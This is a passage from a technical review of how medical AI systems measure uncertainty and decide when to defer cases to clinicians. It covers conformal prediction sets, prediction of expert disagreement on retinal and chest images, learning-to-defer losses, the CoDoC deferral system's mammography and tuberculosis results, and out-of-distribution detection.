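| Help | Accuracy, sets averaging 30 labels | Accuracy, sets averaging 91 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 52% |
| Top answer | 17% | 41% |
| Top ten answers | 36% | 30% |
| Conformal set | 45% | 51% |

With sets of about 91 labels, people did no better than with no help, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding the prediction might be better in such cases. People also overlooked correct labels that were in their sets, which accounted for 60% of their wrong answers on undistorted photographs. The benefit on distorted photographs may also be smaller in practice, because the sets for the selected photographs contained the correct label at least 90% of the time, compared with usually about 80% for other distorted samples.

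A long list of possible diagnoses reduces some readers' accuracy more than others'. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes. An expert who always recognises the right diagnosis is right whenever the list contains it, however long the list is. A reader who picks at random from a list of three is right only a third as often. Real readers fall somewhere in between. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the coverage guarantee has no clear connection to decision-makers' goals and strategies.

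In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran further trials with laypeople and found that giving every group the same coverage made the benefit of the sets more unequal between groups. Groups that were harder for the model got longer sets, which help people less. They recommend equalising set length instead. In medicine, equal lengths could leave out the true diagnosis more often for the groups the model already serves worst. Clinicians may also be better than laypeople at using longer sets.

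### Set size as a signal to defer

Mehrtens and colleagues advise against using conformal prediction to let the AI answer when the set has one diagnosis and refer every other case, because the coverage guarantee applies to all sets taken together, not to the single-diagnosis sets alone. For a test with two possible results, they describe two systems whose sets contain the correct result for 90% of patients. The first gives a single correct result for 80% of patients, a single wrong result for 10% and both results for 10%, so its single results are right eight times out of nine. The second gives both results for 90% of patients and a single wrong result for 10%, so its single results are always wrong.

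Real models usually do much better than the second system on single-diagnosis sets, but this comes from the model's confidence scores. With two diagnoses and the simple nonconformity score, the set size depends only on whether the higher probability passes a threshold, so the rule refers the same cases as a threshold on softmax confidence. The target can also be too low for an accurate model. The lymph node model was right on 97.6% of images from familiar clinics, so simple sets with a 90% target would never list two diagnoses, and some would be empty. A hospital using this rule needs to know the error rate among answered cases, and the threshold can be chosen to bound that rate, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's method.

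Set size can carry more information when there are many possible diagnoses, but only if the differences between those diagnoses matter for treatment. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most sets at high coverage targets contained both categories and gave no guidance on treatment.

Large sets may also mark cases that are hard for both people and the model. In the first experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, people who had no help from the model were less accurate on the items for which it produced larger sets. If the same is true of clinicians, referring the cases with the largest sets would give them the ones they are most likely to get wrong. Set size does not show whether clinicians would still do better than the model on those cases.

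## Predicting which cases experts will disagree about

Softmax confidence, ensembles and conformal sets all measure uncertainty from a model's own predicted diagnoses. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) instead trained a model to predict from a retinal photograph whether doctors would disagree about it. They trained it on how much several doctors' grades for the same photograph differed. A clinic could use these predictions to arrange second opinions for the cases most likely to need them.

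They called this *direct uncertainty prediction* and compared it with *uncertainty via classification*. The second method trains a model to predict what share of doctors would choose each grade, then calculates the expected disagreement from those shares.

### Turning grades into training targets

Doctors graded diabetic retinopathy from 1 (no disease) to 5 (the most advanced stage). If *p*ₗ is the share of an image's grades that equal *l*, one training target is the chance that two random draws from those grades differ:

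*U* = 1 − Σₗ *p*ₗ²

The other target is the variance of the grades, which gives more weight to large differences. Models trained to predict these numbers directly did poorly, so Raghu and colleagues labelled each image "high" or "low", with a cut-off of 0.3 for the disagreement score and about 2/9 for the variance. These are the targets for four invented images with five grades each:

| Grades | Disagreement score | Label | Variance | Label |
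|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | Low | 0 | Low |
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 0.48 | High | 0.24 | High |
| 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 0.48 | High | 2.16 | High |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0.32 | High | 0.16 | Low |

For the grades 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, the disagreement score is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48. Replacing the 3s with 5s leaves this score unchanged but multiplies the variance by nine.

Real images typically had grades from only one to three doctors, which made the labels noisy. Suppose 40% of doctors would grade an image 2 and 60% would grade it 3. Two doctors would still agree 52% of the time, and the image would then get a "low" label. Three doctors would all agree 28% of the time, and five about 9%.

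### Why the classification route can be biased

Doctors may have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's symptoms or medical history. Suppose a group of patients have photographs that the model cannot tell apart. Based on the patients' histories, every doctor refers the same half of them and sends the other half home. The doctors never disagree, but a well-trained classifier gives each option a probability of 50%, which implies a disagreement score of 0.5. A model trained directly on disagreement correctly predicts 0, because all such photographs in its training data have a score of 0.

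In symbols, let *O* be everything the doctors see and *x* = *g*(*O*) the part that the model sees. Let *Y* be a doctor's grade, written as a list with a 1 for the chosen grade and 0 for the others, so that E[*Y* | *O*] gives the share of doctors who would choose each grade. With unlimited data, the two routes learn:

direct prediction: *h*(*x*) = E[ *U*(E[*Y* | *O*]) | *g*(*O*) = *x* ]

via classification: *h*(*x*) = *U*( E[*Y* | *g*(*O*) = *x*] )

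Direct prediction averages the disagreement over all patients who look the same to the model. The classification route first averages these patients' grade distributions, then calculates the disagreement. The disagreement score, variance and entropy are all *concave*, which means that the score of the averaged distribution is at least as high as the average of the separate scores. The classification route's estimate therefore either equals the average disagreement or is too high. For the disagreement score, the excess is Σₗ Var(E[*Y*ₗ | *O*] | *g*(*O*) = *x*), which is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in the example.

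The bias appears only if the hidden information changes the doctors' grades. If the doctors grade only from the photograph the model sees, the theorem is no reason to prefer direct prediction. The bias harms the choice of cases for second opinions only if it varies between images, because overestimating every score by the same amount leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. The theorem also concerns the scores themselves, while the retinal models were trained on "high" and "low" labels.

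A network that cannot tell two kinds of image apart has much the same problem as one that is missing information. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, consider a model that predicts a 50% chance that a cast is needed for each X-ray in a group. Every scan could be ambiguous, or half could clearly show an injury that needs a cast and half clearly not. One label per scan cannot distinguish these situations, but two independent labels can, because half the pairs disagree if the scans are ambiguous and none do if they are clear. The labels reveal only the group's average ambiguity, and the method cannot work for outcomes that happen once per patient.

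Direct prediction also did better than the classification route in a test with no hidden information, so the bias the theorem describes cannot explain all of direct prediction's advantage. On artificially blurred photographs of house numbers, it predicted disagreement between simulated labels with an AUC of 88.0%, compared with 75.8% for the classification route.

### The retinal experiments

Raghu and colleagues set aside 20% of patients for testing. More than 20% of the images had grades on both sides of the threshold for referring a patient to a specialist. They mainly tested whether each model could pick out the images with high disagreement or variance.

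A separate test used images that typically had more than ten grades each, mostly from specialists. Each image also had an *adjudicated* grade, which three doctors reached by grading it separately and then discussing it until they agreed. The models had to predict when the individual doctors' combined grade would differ from the adjudicated one.

| What the model had to predict | Best result via classification | Best result from direct prediction |
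|---|---|---|
| High variance between grades (AUC) | 70.6% | 74.8% |
| High disagreement score (AUC) | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Majority grade differs from adjudicated grade (AUC) | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| Majority found no disease, adjudicators disagreed (AUC) | 81.3% | 84.6% |
| Referral decision differs from adjudicated decision (AUC) | 85.5% | 86.2% |
| Ranking of images by average distance from adjudicated grade (rank correlation) | 0.660 | 0.682 |

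Every direct model beat every classification model on all the adjudicated tests. The direct models ranked the images about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades, and the classification models did about as well as one based on four.

But the advantage was small and depended on the baseline. The simplest classifier had an AUC of 73.4% for high disagreement. Calibrating it and retraining its final layers on images with several grades closed about two thirds of the gap. The paper does not state how many images it used, so it is hard to judge how certain the smaller differences are. It also did not test whether second opinions on the selected patients improved their care.

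### Later models trained on expert votes

Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, gathered the largest recent dataset of this kind, with chest X-ray readings from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. They trained a model to predict from an image how often readers would disagree about each finding. On 300 test images, the average disagreement was 31.8% and the average prediction was 36.0%. Similar averages don't show how well the model ranks images by likely disagreement, which matters more to a hospital choosing cases for a second opinion. A related paper, *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025), predicts how closely experts' outlines of a skin lesion will match.

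Other researchers use expert votes to train the diagnostic model itself. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full distribution of expert labels (*soft labels*) instead of only the most common label, because persistent disagreement between experts often reflects real ambiguity. For the image with grades 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, the target would be 40% for grade 2 and 60% for grade 3, rather than 100% for grade 3. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* trained its model this way, using all its pathologists' annotations.

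Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues showed in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) that expert votes can also help detect a model's errors. They trained one ensemble on the correct labels and a copy on the experts' votes, then added the spread of the first ensemble's predictions to the ambiguity predicted by the second. On images of blood samples that six experts had checked for clumping, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.942, compared with 0.900 for the first ensemble alone. On medical questions with two experts' answers, it rose only from 0.709 to 0.732.

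Ordinary classifiers may capture some of the same information. In *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025), a classifier was generally more uncertain about cases that pathologists disagreed about. *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (2026) tested software that estimates the share of tumour cells carrying PD-L1, a protein relevant to treatment. The software referred the 15% of slides with the most uncertain estimates, and pathologists disagreed less about the remaining slides than about the full set of 114.

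Disagreement is much harder to predict for written medical answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether an AI's answer met a written criterion. Features such as answer length predicted disagreement with an AUC of only 0.58, and numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance.

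### What disagreement means

Experts often disagree even on routine images. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 chest X-rays read by five radiologists. All five agreed that atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) was present in 32 images and absent in 200, but they did not all agree on the other 268.

Some disagreement comes from poor image quality. Sharma and colleagues found that readers used uncertain language in 84% of their interpretations of poor-quality images, compared with 44% for good ones. But they attributed most disagreement between readers to vague definitions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.92 for pneumothorax but only 0.23 for "pleural other", a category that includes scarring, thickening and calcification of the lung's lining. Readers tended to name the specific problem rather than use the category.

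The boundaries between grades can also be unclear. In *CheXTemporal* (2026), two radiologists judged whether findings had changed between X-rays and chose different labels in 45% of 305 cases. Most disagreements were over whether anything had changed, and one radiologist saw improvement while the other saw deterioration in only 11 cases. In *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction* (2025), radiologists put patients in different risk categories in two cases because of how they calculated a cyst's growth rate, not because of the image. Some used exact days and others used whole months.

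Individual readers are also inconsistent. Raghu and colleagues cite research on tuberculosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. These two kinds of disagreement cannot be separated when each doctor grades a case only once. *Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints* can separate them because its two readers each labelled the scans in three sessions, without seeing their earlier labels.

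Experts can agree on a wrong diagnosis. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, asked six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, to diagnose 190 skin images that every one of their neural networks had misclassified. The dermatologists were right 29.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% on 80 images that every network had classified correctly. They agreed less on the difficult images, so a disagreement score would probably flag some of these. But among the 58 melanomas with a majority diagnosis, the majority called 18 ordinary moles. Labelling errors probably don't explain the result, because tissue examination had confirmed the labels of 245 of the 254 difficult images whose label source the investigators could trace.

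### When a second opinion helps

Another reader helps most when individual readers are usually right and make different mistakes. If three independent readers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 90% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. In the second case, a biopsy or another test is likely to be more useful than more opinions on the same image.

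A more specialised reader may also help. *Clinical importance of second-opinion interpretations by radiologists specializing in gynecologic oncology* concluded that specialists' second readings of MRI scans can improve diagnosis and staging. The study included only cases where someone had requested a second opinion, so the benefit could differ for cases chosen by software.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the question was unclear, compared with 13.4% of cases with only genuine medical ambiguity and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the results suggest that asking for missing history may help more than asking another physician.

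Adjudication is useful for resolving disagreements between two readers. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a senior eye specialist reviewed only the images on which two optometrists disagreed. This saves the specialist's time but misses mistakes that both optometrists make. An AI may not be a good tie-breaker. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists split two to one on whether to refer 26 patients, and the software agreed with the majority for only 12 of them.

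### The cost of several labels per case

Most datasets have too few graders to measure disagreement well. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found three or more graders reported for only 41 of 167 datasets used to test AI on eye images. Some developers also discard images when annotators agree too little, as in *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025). This gives cleaner labels but removes the examples most useful for training a model to predict disagreement.

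Readers in the study by Sharma and colleagues spent an average of 6.9 minutes on each X-ray. At that rate, reading each of 1,000 images five times would take 575 hours. Simple grading should be quicker, since these readers also explained their reasoning aloud and traced the areas they were looking at.

Developers can reduce labeling costs by collecting several labels for only some images. Raghu and colleagues first trained a network on all their graded images, then trained a small add-on on only the images with several grades. The add-on's performance changed little once they used at least 30% of the available training data. The choice of experts also matters. When Khalin and colleagues measured ambiguity directly from votes on the blood images, using the three most accurate experts gave the best results, and using all six was only slightly better than using the single most accurate one.

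## Rules that learn when to defer

A case that is hard for the AI may be even harder for the clinician, so a high uncertainty score does not guarantee that deferral will help. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of melanomas without pigment. A model that is unreliable on these lesions would normally pass them to a clinician, but if the clinician misses them even more often, the model's uncertain answer is better.

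Suppose a clinic has 300 photographs of skin lesions, 100 of each type in this invented table, and its doctor has time to examine only 100 of the 300.

| Lesions | Model's chance of error | Doctor's chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moles | 3% | 4% |
| Unusual moles | 20% | 8% |
| Unpigmented lesions | 35% | 45% |

The model alone would make 58 errors. Giving the doctor the most uncertain cases, the unpigmented lesions, would raise the total to 68, while giving the doctor the unusual moles instead would lower it to 46. Learned deferral aims to use the model's and the doctor's past decisions to work out which cases the doctor should take.

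*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) compared doctors' errors with an AI's on retinal photographs that several doctors had graded, using adjudicated grades as the truth. When deciding whether to refer a patient to a specialist, the doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the AI about 4%, but on about 5% of the images the doctors were less likely than the AI to be wrong.

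The investigators trained one small network to predict the AI's errors and another to predict disagreement between doctors, as a stand-in for the doctors' errors. They had the AI grade the images where its predicted advantage was greatest and divided the doctors' grades among the rest, so each of those images got more readings. With the best division, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. Ranking the images by the AI's uncertainty alone also beat both the AI and the doctors, but by less. Ranking them by the true difference in error rates worked much better than ranking by the predicted difference, so better predictions of who will be wrong could reduce errors further. A clinic might gain less than the study did, because it would have to choose the division in advance.

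### Replacing the fixed cost of a referral

Chow's rule charges the same cost for every referral. Madras and colleagues replaced that cost with the clinician's own loss on the case. If *s* is 1 when the model defers and 0 when it answers, the loss for one training case is

(1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × (clinician's loss + *γ*)

where *γ* is an optional charge for the clinician's time. They proved that this becomes the older objective, with a fixed cost per rejection, if the clinician's loss is the same on every case.

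No clinicians took part in their tests. In one test, a network used health insurance data to predict whether patients had illnesses that raise the risk of death. A second network, which also had each patient's main condition, stood in for the clinician, and the investigators reversed 30% of its predictions for men. The model that learned to defer passed on more women and fewer men than a model that deferred based only on its own errors. A simpler version, which used two thresholds on the model's score, could not make this adjustment because the score does not indicate the patient's sex.

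Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the objective as the error rate of the whole team. Let *h*(*x*) be the model's diagnosis for image *x*, *m* the clinician's diagnosis and *y* the truth, and let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the rule defers and 0 if it does not. The error rate is then

*L*(*h*, *r*) = P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y* and *r*(*x*) = 0) + P(*m* ≠ *y* and *r*(*x*) = 1)

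The best model still gives the most probable diagnosis when it answers. The best rule defers when

max *p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ P(*m* = *y* | *x*)

that is, when the clinician is at least as likely as the model to be right about such an image.

### A loss that a network can learn from

The team's error rate is hard to minimise directly because the number of errors changes in jumps as the network's weights change. Developers therefore minimise a smoother function, called a *surrogate loss*. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the best possible decisions, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network.

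The surrogate that Madras and colleagues used is not consistent. When Mozannar and Sontag applied their own version of it to everyday photographs, the system learned never to defer, because the network's loss on its training photographs shrank towards zero while the simulated expert's loss stayed constant.

Their alternative treats deferral as one more possible diagnosis. The network has an extra output for "defer", and the softmax turns all the outputs into probabilities *q*. The loss for one training case is

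−log *q*(true diagnosis) − [clinician was right] × log *q*(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 otherwise. The network always gains by raising the probability of the true diagnosis, but it gains by raising the probability of "defer" only on cases that the clinician got right.

Suppose a radiograph has a 70% chance of showing a pneumothorax, and the clinician is right on 80% of such images. A network that minimises this loss assigns each diagnosis its true probability divided by 1 + 0.8, and deferral 0.8 / (1 + 0.8). The outputs are 0.39 for "pneumothorax", 0.17 for "no pneumothorax" and 0.44 for "defer", so the image goes to the clinician. If the clinician were right only 60% of the time, the outputs would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the network would classify the image as "pneumothorax".

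*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that consistency does not guarantee that minimising this loss, or any of several successors, will find an error-free combination of model and rule, even if the chosen type of network could represent one.

### Training the model and the rule together

Developers can also train a diagnostic model on its own, train a second model to predict when the clinician will be right, and defer when the clinician's predicted accuracy is higher than the diagnostic model's. This method is consistent too, but the diagnostic model never adapts to the clinician. That is a drawback when the network is too simple to learn every kind of case, because it should then concentrate on those that clinicians get wrong.

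Mozannar and Sontag simulated this with 200 artificial datasets, each with two groups of cases and an expert who specialised in one of them. With very simple models, joint training made the team 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than separate training. It also needed less data. With only 2,000 everyday photographs for training, the jointly trained team was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the separately trained team.

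They also used CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest radiographs, with a simulated radiologist. In the main version, the radiologist was always right about patients with support devices, such as tubes, and right 70% of the time about everyone else. Across five findings, joint training's best AUC was about 0.02 to 0.04 higher than separate training's. Deferring cases when the model's confidence fell below a threshold did worst. Most patients did not have a given finding, so the model was very confident in its negative answers and never deferred them, even when it had missed disease.

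Predicting the clinician's errors helps only if they follow a pattern. When the simulated radiologist was equally accurate on all patients, separate training did no better than the confidence threshold. Real radiologists' errors may be harder to predict than errors that depend on a visible tube. *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) also trained a model jointly with its routing policy and reported benefits for detecting breast cancer metastases.

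All of these methods need recorded clinician decisions, which are expensive to collect. Mozannar and Sontag tried predicting the missing ones. They started with a simulated expert's labels for 5,000 everyday photographs, trained a model to predict the expert's errors, and used its predictions in place of labels for another 50,000. The resulting team of classifier and simulated expert was right on 96.3% of test photographs. Training the parts separately gave 95.1%, no better than the simulated expert alone at 95.2%.

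### Fixed models, several clinicians and limited time

A hospital usually cannot retrain a product it has bought, which rules out joint training. In a *two-stage* method, developers train the diagnostic model first and leave it unchanged while they train the deferral rule. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (2024) proves guarantees for this approach when the model predicts a number, such as a measurement, rather than a diagnosis.

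The rule can also choose between several clinicians. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), the second stage learns to assign each case to the most suitable expert. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) trained the model together with a rule for deferring to several experts. They tested the method on house numbers and everyday photographs, not medical images.

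With several readers, the rule subtracts a penalty for each reader's time from their chance of being right, and picks the reader with the highest result. Suppose the AI is right on 83% of cases like the present one, a general radiologist on 88% and a chest specialist on 95%. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.02 errors for the general radiologist, 0.10 for the specialist and zero for the AI, the results are 0.83 for the AI, 0.86 for the general radiologist and 0.85 for the specialist. The case goes to the general radiologist, although the specialist is the most accurate.

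A limit on the number of readings is easy to apply with one clinician. Mozannar and Sontag rank the cases by how far the "defer" output exceeds the highest diagnosis output, and defer from the top of the list until the clinician has no time left. Separate limits for several clinicians are harder to apply. Suppose Dr A and Dr B each have time for one more radiograph. On a routine image, Dr A is right 95% of the time and Dr B 90%. On a difficult one, Dr A is right 90% of the time and Dr B 60%. If each image goes to the best available reader as it arrives, and the routine one arrives first, Dr A reads it and Dr B is left with the difficult one. Together they would average 1.55 correct answers out of two. Swapping the images raises this to 1.80. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) and *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity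 Constraints* (2026) deal with such limits.

A clinician's accuracy can also change after the rule has learned it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) addresses tiredness, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses changes over time.

### CoDoC, a rule for locked models

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues presented CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), a two-stage system designed for commercial products that hospitals cannot alter. *Nature Medicine* published the work in July 2023. CoDoC learns its rule from three facts about each past case: the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's decision, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or another test. It does not use the images. For a new patient, it uses the AI's score to either accept the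 AI's answer or send the image to clinicians, who read it without AI.

CoDoC calculates the advantage of deferring at each score *z*:

*A*(*z*) = *λ* · *p*(*z* | diseased) · (TPR(*z*) − *a*) + (1 − *λ*) · *p*(*z* | healthy) · (TNR(*z*) − (1 − *a*))

The densities *p*(*z* | diseased) and *p*(*z* | healthy) describe how common the score is among diseased and healthy patients. TPR(*z*) is the share of diseased patients with that score whom clinicians call positive, and TNR(*z*) is the share of healthy patients with that score whom they call negative. The value of *a* is 1 if the AI's answer at that score is positive and 0 if negative. The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of sensitivity relative to specificity. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is above zero.

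Take a score at which the AI's answer is negative. Let *λ* be 0.5, the densities 0.2 for diseased patients and 1.0 for healthy ones, and the clinicians' rates 0.6 for diseased patients and 0.93 for healthy ones. The advantage is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 × (0.93 − 1) = 0.060 − 0.035 = +0.025

The AI calls every patient at this score healthy, so deferring to clinicians can only improve sensitivity and worsen specificity. The gain outweighs the loss, so CoDoC defers the case. If clinicians were right about only 85% of the healthy patients, the advantage of deferring would be −0.015 and CoDoC would leave the case to the AI.

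The weight *λ* applies to rates rather than numbers of patients, which matters when disease is rare. In the UK test data, 414 of 25,856 women had cancer, so a *λ* of 0.5 would make one missed cancer count as much as about 61 false alarms.

### Smoothing when there are few cancers

CoDoC has to estimate the densities and the clinicians' rates from past cases, and screening data contain few cancers. One US dataset had only 26 for tuning the rule. Suppose the AI missed a cancer that it scored at 0.30, clinicians caught it, and both were right about every case that scored between 0.20 and 0.30. A deferral region that starts at 0.21 then does as well on the past cases as one that starts at 0.29, but only the first would send a future patient who scored 0.25 to a clinician.

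CoDoC uses *kernel density estimation*, which spreads each past case over nearby scores, turning a few scattered points into smooth curves. The estimated advantage then crosses zero at definite scores, which become the edges of the deferral region. Too much smoothing would hide real differences, so the investigators chose the amount using a separate set of validation cases.

Earlier researchers working on decision referral in mammography had searched directly for the best thresholds. Direct search and smoothing gave nearly identical results when the tuning set was large. On the small US set, smoothing did better on new cases.

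### What CoDoC achieved on old records

The table gives the main results, with sensitivity before specificity in each cell. These are all simulated team accuracies, based on clinicians' past decisions.

| Cases and goal | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, higher sensitivity | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 95.1% |
| UK mammograms, higher specificity | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
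| First US mammogram set, higher sensitivity | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% | 56.9% / 87.5% |
| First US mammogram set, higher specificity | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% | 50.0% / 91.2% |
| Second US mammogram set | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

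In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this process and was tuned for higher specificity, readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case, and recalls for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women.

The most widely repeated result from this test is a 25% cut in false positives, which appears in the preprint's abstract and in Google DeepMind's announcement of the published paper, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* by Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023). But in the preprint's table, specificity rises from 96.1% to 96.9%, which lowers the false-positive rate from 3.9% to 3.1%, a reduction of about 20%. Rounding cannot explain the difference. Dvijotham and Cemgil also wrote that CoDoC cut false positives without missing any true positives. The sensitivities show only that CoDoC caught about as many cancers in total as double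 reading, so it may have missed some that double reading caught and caught others instead.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested deferral to the first reader alone. They described one version as more accurate than double reading and as needing only 15% of a single reader's workload. Its specificity was slightly higher than double reading's (96.5% vs. 96.1%), but its sensitivity was lower (64.4% vs. 67.6%). On the UK test set, the lower sensitivity amounts to about 13 more missed cancers.

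The second US result looks the most impressive, but its test set included only about 30 cancers. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity, greatly reduced false alarms and cut their readings by 53%. The sensitivities correspond to one missed cancer each for CoDoC and the radiologists, and four for the AI alone.

Since CoDoC uses only the AI's score, it can adapt to a group of patients only if their scores differ. In the UK mammogram data, the AI's specificity for women over 70 was much worse than the first reader's. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases, although it wasn't given their ages. That recovered much of the lost specificity, but the AI and clinicians together still did no better than the first reader. The relation between scores and errors can also change at a new hospital.

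### When no score-based rule helps

The tuberculosis evaluation used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Radiologists and five commercial AI systems judged who needed a sputum test for the disease. CoDoC raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points for the systems from manufacturers 1, 2 and 3, while sensitivity fell by at most half a point. This required a radiologist to read the X-rays of roughly one in every three or four people.

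For manufacturers 4 and 5, specificity rose by 2.9 and 2.6 points, but sensitivity fell by 1.3 and 1.0 points. Raising the AI's threshold would produce much the same trade-off without any radiologists. Deferral added little because these two systems were already far more accurate than the radiologists.

Dvijotham and colleagues then estimated the best result that any score-based rule could achieve. They allowed CoDoC up to ten separate deferral regions and trained it on the test cases, which would be invalid in an ordinary evaluation. Even so, it barely improved on the AI from manufacturers 4 and 5. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before buying a deferral system. A poor result would exclude only rules that use the score alone, because a rule that also used the image might still find cases where radiologists do better.

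### Deferral with AI advice

CoDoC chooses between the AI and clinicians who work without it, while the rule in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* can also show clinicians the AI's output. AI advice helps radiologists on some findings and not on others, so the rule is designed to show it only where it helps. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, from earlier in 2026, also combines deferral with advice.

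The main test of the guidance method used Collab-CXR, a public collection of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. Different radiologists had read different images, so the investigators pooled their readings into one composite reader. They trained only the routing rule, which routed each of 14 findings separately. The table gives the share of correct decisions across images and findings.

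| Dataset | AI alone | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | Best rule without the advice option | Best rule with the advice option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

Only the Collab-CXR results include real readings made with AI advice. For CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, the investigators simulated the AI's answers and the assisted readings by reversing correct labels at random, with a different error rate for each finding.

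On Collab-CXR, the best rule deferred 38.2% of decisions. A rule given only the name of the finding did just as well, at 97.5%. For each finding, that rule makes the same choice for every patient, such as always trusting the AI for one and always asking an assisted radiologist for another. The gain may therefore come from learning which reader suits each finding rather than from recognising difficult images.

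The rule without the advice option should have done at least as well as either reader alone, because it could choose the better reader for each finding. It probably failed to learn this from such a small dataset. The paper suggests overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training data. The formal surrogate loss also did poorly. With it, the best rule that could offer advice was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 97.5% for a network trained to predict whether each option would be correct. The loss's consistency guarantee applies to unlimited data, and there were only 324 images.

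Raghu and colleagues and Dvijotham and colleagues had already tested deferral on real clinicians' decisions. Collab-CXR adds readings by radiologists who had seen the AI's output. But those radiologists did not know that a rule had chosen them for a case, so the 97.5% team accuracy is still simulated. Pooling the readings also obscures differences between radiologists, so a rule that suits the composite reader may not suit the radiologist on duty.

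## Unfamiliar images and performance at new hospitals

A deferral rule can work well on one hospital's records and fail on images unlike those the model was trained on, which researchers call *out-of-distribution inputs*. They include a wrist X-ray sent to a chest X-ray model by mistake and an ordinary chest X-ray from a new machine. Software can check each image for signs that it is unfamiliar. A hospital also needs to check whether the model's accuracy, uncertainty scores and thresholds still hold for its own patients.

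### How detectors recognise an unfamiliar image

The simplest detectors measure image quality, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, without using the diagnosis. They flag a dark retinal photograph but not a sharp, well-lit photograph of the wrong organ.

Other detectors use an image's *features*, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. Images with the same diagnosis tend to form a cluster. The *Mahalanobis distance*, a common choice according to Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measures how far a new image lies from the nearest cluster:

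*d*(*x*) = minₖ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ)

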